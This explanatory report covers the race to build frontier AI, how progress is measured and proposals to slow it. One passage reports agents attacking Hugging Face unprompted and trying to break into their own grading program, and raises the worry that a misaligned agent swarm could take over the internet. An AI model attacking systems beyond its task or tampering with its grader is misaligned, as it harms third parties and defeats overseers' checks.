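# What slowing AI development would mean, and who has reason to slow it

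## Who is racing to build advanced AI, and how far apart are they?

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They train large general-purpose models and sell access to them or give them away. The models write software, answer questions, analyse documents and work as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The field is commonly described as a race because each company wants the most capable model, or one nearly as capable at a lower price, and both governments see the outcome as important to national strength. People have proposed slowing AI development since at least 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies backed the idea.

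The *frontier* is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date, whether or not the system is for sale. A developer's *lead* over a rival is how much earlier it reaches a given capability, and the rival's *lag* is the same length of time.

### From pretraining to release

Developers first pretrain a model by running a neural network over enormous quantities of text, code and images, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training makes the network useful. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)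 credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and describes it as harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

A developer's employees usually get a new model first. They use it for their own work, including work on its successor, while other staff test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The developer then releases the model in one of several ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes a single underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Engineers call these models open-weight, and they call models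 that stay on the developer's servers closed.

AI companies can use models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders who compare products learn about the most advanced models late. Between August and October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from that investigation, whose training runs ended between July and October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes them as better than any the public has seen.

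The pace of AI research depends on computing power, data, human labour and, more recently, coding agents, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the company's internal measurements. OpenAI estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents are good at monitoring training runs (79%) and poor at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

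Most ideas still come from people. iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's safety researchers and those who handle the later stages of training said people came up with every core idea behind the company's latest models, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

### The developers and what they want

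Three American companies trade the top places: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta, with its Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) have mostly trailed them. In China, the best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which have published model weights.

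OpenAI and Anthropic are competing most immediately for revenue, which pays for the chips they need to build their next models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He estimates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. He puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. Investors provide additional money. Anthropic was still preparing its stock market debut when ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) appeared on 6 November, and two weeks later Newsroom America mentioned a "blockbuster" offering.

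Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue, and both have existing products to defend against chatbots. All of these companies compete on price as well as capability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta priced Muse Ember, a model for repetitive agent work, at ten cents per million input tokens (fragments of text). According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that its newest model beats Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task.

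Talent and ideas matter too, and they move between companies. Meta rebuilt its AI division in 2025 around newly hired researchers after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Anthropic guards its methods so closely that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

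For governments, national advantage is also at stake. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's AI Index, the United States produced 50 models and China 30; American private investment was $285.9 billion, while China leads in top research papers and robots. China's president, Xi Jinping, said in September that his country would develop a digital cloud platform for the BRICS countries to support AI development and training.

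### Two yardsticks

Any single test of AI models stops being useful within one to three years, as models reach the top score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

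In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. iXBT reports that OpenAI's version of the calculation gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

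METR's *time horizon* uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, records how long the people take, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success (or 80% in a stricter version). A three-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person three hours, not that it can work for three hours.

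The journalist Timothy B. Lee traces the time horizon from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR's margin of error for the last value ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made its limit hard to estimate. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, gives the new horizon as about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

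The measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year would imply a doubling about every four months. They also share the weakness of relying on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI does on real research tasks. OpenAI's figures give him some support, since a success rate below half on tasks of two to four hours seems inconsistent with a time horizon of a week. But those figures depend on which tasks OpenAI's staff chose to hand over, and the company warns that the mix may have changed as the models improved. The time horizon is more reliable for comparing models and rates of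 progress than for forecasting what a model will do in an office.

### How long a lead lasts

The top AI models usually don't lead for long. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That figure counts changes between models, including when a company overtakes its own. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch's data, reports only 12 changes between companies over a longer period, starting in March 2023.

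The margins between the leading models are also small. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. At a rate of 14 points a year, a two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

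The rankings changed again in November. Claude Fable 5.2, released on the 9th, took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second, and by the 18th Google had released a successor to Carbon.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, or by 8 points. At the frontier's average pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two measures can differ like this because the frontier advances in jumps, so neither figure is as exact as it looks.

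The Chinese lag is harder to estimate. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind those two models, is better evidence. K3 was also the highest-ranked open-weight model at the time, which suggests that the four-month figure for open-weight models is a fair guess at the Chinese lag in 2026.

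In April Caixin Global had already reported near parity, with the best American model 2.7% ahead in the AI Index. This need not contradict Epoch, because converting a percentage difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising. A larger uncertainty is that all these comparisons use only models outsiders can test. If American developers keep their strongest models in-house for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lag is longer than these comparisons show.

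### The turn of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He gives two reasons for supporting a slowdown now.

One is speed. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could happen too fast for people to understand and control the results. METR's researchers were working inside Anthropic when the essay appeared, and their findings partly support him. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch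 index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out weaknesses in METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falls to 1.4 once METR includes other companies' models. The dates also fit only loosely, since METR's acceleration begins well before the summer of 2026, and other causes probably mattered more at first. Epoch's index for the whole field has climbed in a nearly straight line since late 2024. The case for a sudden acceleration is therefore much stronger for one company than for the frontier as a whole.

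His other reason is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He does not treat the incident as one company's failure, because other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe ones.

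His remedy, *pacing*, means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He would start with outside evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic took on its own, then move to coordination among companies in democratic countries and finally among governments. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call, though Hassabis, who said the direction was correct, wanted to reassess some elements. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators while asking companies to spread AI's benefits faster. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the call as fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. The essay came after a July letter from employees and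 partial pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Legislative proposals followed in November.

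## What would count as slowing AI development?

Slowing AI development means that the most advanced systems reach given capabilities later than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what developers would have built without the restraint, so the pace of progress alone can't show whether development has slowed. If a law takes effect in January and the best model a year later is far more capable than the best one available when the law began, the law may still have slowed development, because without it the later model might have been better still. A disappointing year wouldn't prove that the law had worked, since a chip shortage or a technical obstacle would look much the same from outside.

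People can agree about what a proposal would do and still disagree about whether it is a slowdown. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on pacing, with ideas for legislation. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, objected that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Suppose the top score on the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year today, AI assistance would soon push this to 28, and a law holds it to 20. The field would then move more slowly than it would without the law but faster than it does today, so someone who thinks today's pace is already too dangerous would have little reason to be pleased. Any claim that a measure would slow AI also depends on a forecast. If the acceleration in this example never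 comes, the law changes nothing, because growth stays below 20 anyway.

### Where a slowdown can act

A government could limit the inputs to AI development, such as chips, electricity and money. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Developers would still have their existing data centres, and their researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, so progress at the frontier would slow only gradually, as growth in computing power ran out.

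Limits on training directly affect how capable the most advanced models become. A company can also slow work on its next model by restricting how its own staff use a finished one, since coding agents now do part of the research.

Outsiders mostly see releases, but delaying a release slows the frontier least. Suppose a company finishes a model in October and postpones its release from November to March. The public gets the model four months late, but the frontier moved in October, and the company's researchers have been using the model since then. METR found three such unreleased models at Anthropic. In response to Amodei's first essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

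A late release does affect development indirectly. The company loses revenue that would have paid for chips, and its rivals lose the chance to train their own models on the new model's answers, a shortcut known as distillation. But chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments, so the net effect could be to slow progress at the frontier or to speed it up.

Governments could also slow AI's spread through the economy, for example by taxing its use or restricting it in some professions. That would give workers and institutions time to adapt, so it makes sense as a response to fears of mass unemployment. But it would do little about the risk that a developer loses control of a model before releasing it.

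### Lower rates, delays, pauses and ceilings

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts drew several of these distinctions in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), before the 2023 calls for a pause. She wrote that slowing dangerous AI could mean reducing the general speed of progress, as would happen if funding declined. It could also mean moving people and money from risky work to other work, or halting a category of work until researchers have strong confidence in its safety. Such a halt might be permanent if a kind of system is intrinsically unsafe. She deliberately included rules aimed only at safety, because requiring developers to show that a step is safe before they take it tends to delay the step.

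Grace also thought people pictured either terrorism or an implausible global agreement when they heard "slow down AI", so she listed many ordinary ways to do it. Laboratories could publish less research, chip makers could choose their customers more carefully, and researchers could agree in advance on precautions for well-defined situations.

The forms of slowing differ in how their effects develop over time. The figures below start from a time horizon of 40 hours, about the working week that METR's November estimate implies, and assume that it doubles every four months, reaching 40 × 2^(*t*/4) hours after *t* months. They also assume that the whole field obeys the restraint and that progress afterwards resumes at its old rate.

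| Form of slowing | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Six-week delay | 252 hours | 2,016 hours |
| Six-month pause | 113 hours | 905 hours |
| Lower rate: doubling every eight months | 113 hours | 320 hours |
| Ceiling at 160 hours | 160 hours | 160 hours |

A delay or a pause moves the whole curve to the right, so the horizon stays a fixed percentage below where it would have been. With a lower growth rate, that percentage keeps increasing. The six-month pause and the halved rate give the same horizon after one year, but after two years the horizon is nearly three times as long with the pause as with the halved rate. The ceiling has no effect for the first eight months and then stops growth until someone raises it, which nobody intends to do if the ceiling is a permanent ban.

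### Slowing only the dangerous parts

*Differential technology development* means slowing dangerous technologies relative to technologies that protect against them. It corresponds to Grace's idea of moving effort from risky work to other work. Its purpose is to avoid a uniform slowdown, which can waste much of the added time. If safety research slows as much as capability research, each new capability arrives later but with no better technical protection, although governments and the public still have longer to prepare.

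Anthropic is trying a small version of this. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use the model to make later models more capable. They may still use it for security and safety research once the company confirms that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The two kinds of work are hard to separate because many abilities serve both. An agent that fixes bugs in training code helps a safety team and a capabilities team equally, and a model that finds flaws in software helps its users whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them.

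A month's delay when models are nearly dangerous could be worth more than a month several years earlier, because safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones. Grace reports the view that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop to do safety work. The plan's weakness is that somebody must recognise the right moment and stop when the commercial reward for continuing is probably highest.

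### What the main proposals would slow

An open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 1,000 scientists and business leaders backed it, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the passage in a draft of its data-centre bill.

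The pause would have temporarily stopped the training of models above a certain level of power. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4, building products with it, testing new algorithms on smaller models and ordering chips. The limit would also have been hard to apply, because developers learn how powerful a model is mainly by training it.

The same draft quotes a later call, backed by Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely, along with strong public support. It would cap AI's capabilities without limiting how fast developers could approach that cap.

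In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. The blogger thezvi complains that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The complaint is fair, since objections to stopping alone don't automatically apply to a rule that covers everyone.

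Amodei's proposed law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Three of its five principles concern information and oversight: risk assessments that cover training and internal use as well as release, mandatory testing and audits, and independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two principles address pace more directly.

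One proposal is a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. The company's researchers would continue with the previous model during the wait, so it would lose only part of that time. A 90-day wait would set the company back 15 days if the new model would have made research 20% faster than the old one does, and 45 days if it would have doubled the speed. The rule would therefore slow the field more as AI takes over more of the research, which is what Amodei wants from a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait would also limit development to about four generations a year, however fast the models work.

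Yoon thinks waiting periods of this length would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Their effect would also depend heavily on how the law defined "much more capable", since a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it.

The other principle is a set of capability thresholds. Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model that exceeded certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. This would slow development only if safety work fell behind. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that case-by-case regulation can work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They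 fear that companies would carry on as before with official approval. Their objection applies to any threshold that depends on testing, including OpenAI's.

**OpenAI's adjustable limit.** A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as people gained confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grew. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

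The limit relative to people probably wouldn't slow development at first. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman expects monitoring and alignment to constrain progress in the near term. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit. Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law.

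OpenAI would measure capability using *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This gap is serious because reasoning models have driven much of the recent progress, which a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed.

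**The Sanders and Casar bill.** In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

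How much the permanent ban would stop depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The first wording sets a much lower threshold, and a strict regulator might apply it to models already on sale.

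The bill also has a selective part. Casar says it would immediately halt particular capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons and creating new AI in place of human researchers. Less advanced systems could continue. Development abroad could also continue, because the bill can only direct the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls.

### How much is six weeks?

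Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Suppose every developer did the same, the frontier slipped by the full six weeks, and nobody made up the lost time.

If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay is about 0.34 of a doubling and would reduce the horizon at any later date by 21% (2^(−0.34) ≈ 0.79). With the faster doubling time of 3.6 months that The Information attributed to METR, the reduction would be 23%. On the Epoch index, at 15 points a year, the delay would lower the score by about 1.7 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

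These numbers are small compared with what Amodei hopes to achieve. He wrote in his September essay that slowing could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays. If critical models are two years away at the current pace, the field could also gain that year by running at two-thirds of that pace the whole time.

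Outsiders would struggle to detect a six-week delay. It would have lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 21%, from 12 hours to about nine and a half, which is well within the margin of error. The Epoch index is less volatile, but a typical model leads it for more than six weeks, so the delay would look like an ordinary gap between releases.

A large, lasting change in pace would be easier to see. If the pace halved, the index would be about seven points below its trend after a year. Outsiders still couldn't tell from the scores whether developers had held back or run into technical trouble. Developers who wanted credit for restraint would have an incentive to describe technical trouble as caution.

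Evidence from inside the companies would help more. Evaluators with employee-like access could check training schedules, when runs started, and who was using a new model and for what. Published figures are weaker evidence. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity as a step towards a shared measure of progress, but Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. They also come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The companies also lack information about one another. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

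### Would progress rebound after a pause?

These calculations all assume that progress resumes at its old rate. Critics of pauses often expect a *rebound*, a period of faster progress caused by chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause. Researchers often call this accumulated potential an *overhang*. During a six-month ban on large training runs, for example, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms in small experiments. When the ban ended, developers could train a much larger and more efficient model than they could before it.

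A complete rebound would return the frontier to its original path and leave no lasting delay. If the field recovered half of the lost time, a six-month pause would delay progress by three months. Rebound can also make progress more abrupt. Developers might go straight from a modest model to a very powerful one, without the intermediate models from which they would have learned what goes wrong. A pause could then leave more time early on but less later, when it is most valuable.

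The size of the rebound depends on what the restraint allows to continue. The 2023 letter was vulnerable to a rebound because it covered training but not chips or small experiments. Anthropic's current delay is similarly vulnerable because the company's small-scale research continues. A limit on new data centres would leave fewer unused chips when it ended, but algorithms would still improve. A limit on the computing power that companies may use for research would slow that improvement too, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments.

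There are good reasons to expect a rebound to be incomplete. Some problems only show up in large training runs, so researchers who can't do large runs learn about them later. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, and a long pause would reduce both their revenue and their reasons to invest. Putting a huge number of chips to work on one model also takes time, even for a company with plenty of money. Grace warns against treating any force in AI development as unlimited, which makes a temporary delay seem worthless. The size of a rebound is a practical question, and it could recover anywhere from none to all of the lost time.

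There is little direct evidence on whether AI progress would rebound after a pause, because the whole field has never paused. The arrival of reasoning models explains the rapid progress after GPT-4's long stay in first place better than a rebound does. The pattern looks a little like a rebound, but no rule was holding developers back at the time. Individual companies' pauses have been too short and too hard to observe to settle the question.

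Unlike a pause, slower growth in computing power leaves no stock of unused chips at the end. Its effect depends on whether finding better algorithms requires more computing power. Suppose that half of the growth in time horizons comes from additional computing power and half from better algorithms. If those algorithms would appear anyway, halving the growth of computing power cuts overall growth by a quarter and lengthens the doubling time from four months to a little over five. If researchers need ever more computing power to find them, overall growth halves and the doubling time lengthens to eight months. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach 2,560 hours after about 32 months in the first case and four years in the second, compared with two years on the current trend.

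METR tentatively concludes that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that progress depends on more than computing power. If METR is right, limits on chips would slow the field less than the eight-month figure implies, and limits on using new models for AI research would matter more.

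## Why does a developer that falls behind not slow the field?

The calculations so far assumed that every developer obeys the same restraint. If only one developer slows down, the field may not slow at all. Let C₁, C₂, C₃, … be the developers' capabilities at a given moment. The frontier is max(C₁, C₂, C₃, …), so lowering any capability except the largest does not change it.

### Delay equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter

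Suppose two developers improve at the same speed and the leader is three months ahead. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the follower is still about six weeks behind when the leader resumes. Nobody has passed the leader's level during the pause, so the frontier reaches every later capability six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of the follower and pauses for six months. The follower reaches the leader's old level after three months and starts moving the frontier itself, so the frontier is delayed by three months. The rest of the pause adds no further delay and only leaves the old leader three months behind its rival. If the follower pauses instead, the frontier doesn't slow, however long the pause lasts.

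A pause therefore delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. The same limit applies to a developer that slows down without stopping. If the leader in this example works at half speed, its lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after six months. By then the frontier is three months late, and the delay stops growing.

Delaying the frontier by a given number of months therefore requires restraining every developer less than that many months behind. One unrestrained company two months behind the leader limits the delay to two months, even if ten others stop for a year.

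### Who would have to stop today?

As of 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, Google's three-point gap equals about 11 weeks of progress. The table applies the rule to these scores and, for China, to the lag of four to seven months estimated earlier.

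| Who stops for a year | Nearest developer still working | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic and OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | About 11 weeks |
| Every American developer | Chinese developers | Four to seven months |

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. By this arithmetic, the United States can't gain that much time by restraining only its own companies, unless Chinese developers are much further behind than they appear from public models, or something else holds them back, most obviously export controls on chips.

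The 11 weeks are a rough figure. In September, Lee had given Astra 166 points on the same index, so Epoch's estimate for one model moved by as much as the gap between Google and the leaders. Public scores can also be badly out of date. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scores 157, which would have put Google about ten months behind. Six weeks later the apparent gap was 11 weeks. Google's apparent gain of nine points represents nearly eight months of progress, which it presumably didn't make in those six weeks. It had a much better model in development that outsiders couldn't see.

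The gaps also vary by ability. On Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 and Astra both score 171. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160, about what the best closed models scored six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn, however, that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. If every developer of closed models stopped improving its models' hacking skills, the rule implies a delay of about half a year. After that, anyone could download and modify the model at the frontier, which could be worse than the same abilities arriving sooner behind a company's safeguards.

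### Unequal speeds and hidden models

The rule rests on three assumptions that are not quite true: that developers improve at the same speed, that a pause stops a company's progress, and that no developer's pace affects another's.

If the follower is slower than the leader, the leader's pause delays the frontier by more than the rule implies. A follower working at two-thirds of the leader's speed needs four and a half months to cover a three-month gap, and then it advances the frontier more slowly than the leader would have. If the follower is faster, the pause delays the frontier by less than the rule implies. If it would have overtaken the leader in six months anyway, the pause makes no difference to the frontier after that date.

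Developers' speeds may diverge as AI takes over more AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up to about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but this relies heavily on models the public can't use. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, and someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. A developer that works twice as fast as its rivals adds a month to its lead every month. If one company pulled away in this way, its own decision to stop could delay the frontier by a long time, but it would also have the most to lose by stopping then.

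It isn't clear that any company has pulled away. METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own past, and other companies have internal models too.

### How one developer's pace affects the others

Developers learn from each other, compete for customers, and share investors, staff and suppliers. Because of these connections, one company's pause can slow the field either more or less than the simple rule implies.

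**Copying.** A leader helps its followers by publishing methods, releasing models whose answers they can train on, and showing that something works. A pause eventually takes this help away, but a follower three months behind still has three months of the leader's results to copy, so it loses little until it catches up. Suppose that copying accounts for a third of the follower's speed. In the six-month pause example, the follower catches up after three months and then makes only two months' progress in the remaining three. At the end of the pause, the frontier is four months late instead of three.

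Developers can copy an advance quickly, as they did with reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and coding. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, but DeepSeek had also developed its own training method, and much of the help it got from OpenAI may have been simply knowing that such a model was possible. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and an account of its training. It also trained several small models on R1's answers, which gave them much of R1's reasoning ability. Within weeks, university researchers had cheaply reproduced parts of the method.

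Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help its rivals. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions in METR's report partly by saying that explaining the speedup might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so secrecy serves the company's interests as well as its stated concern for safety. If the secrecy works, it slows rivals without slowing Anthropic, so Anthropic's lead grows.

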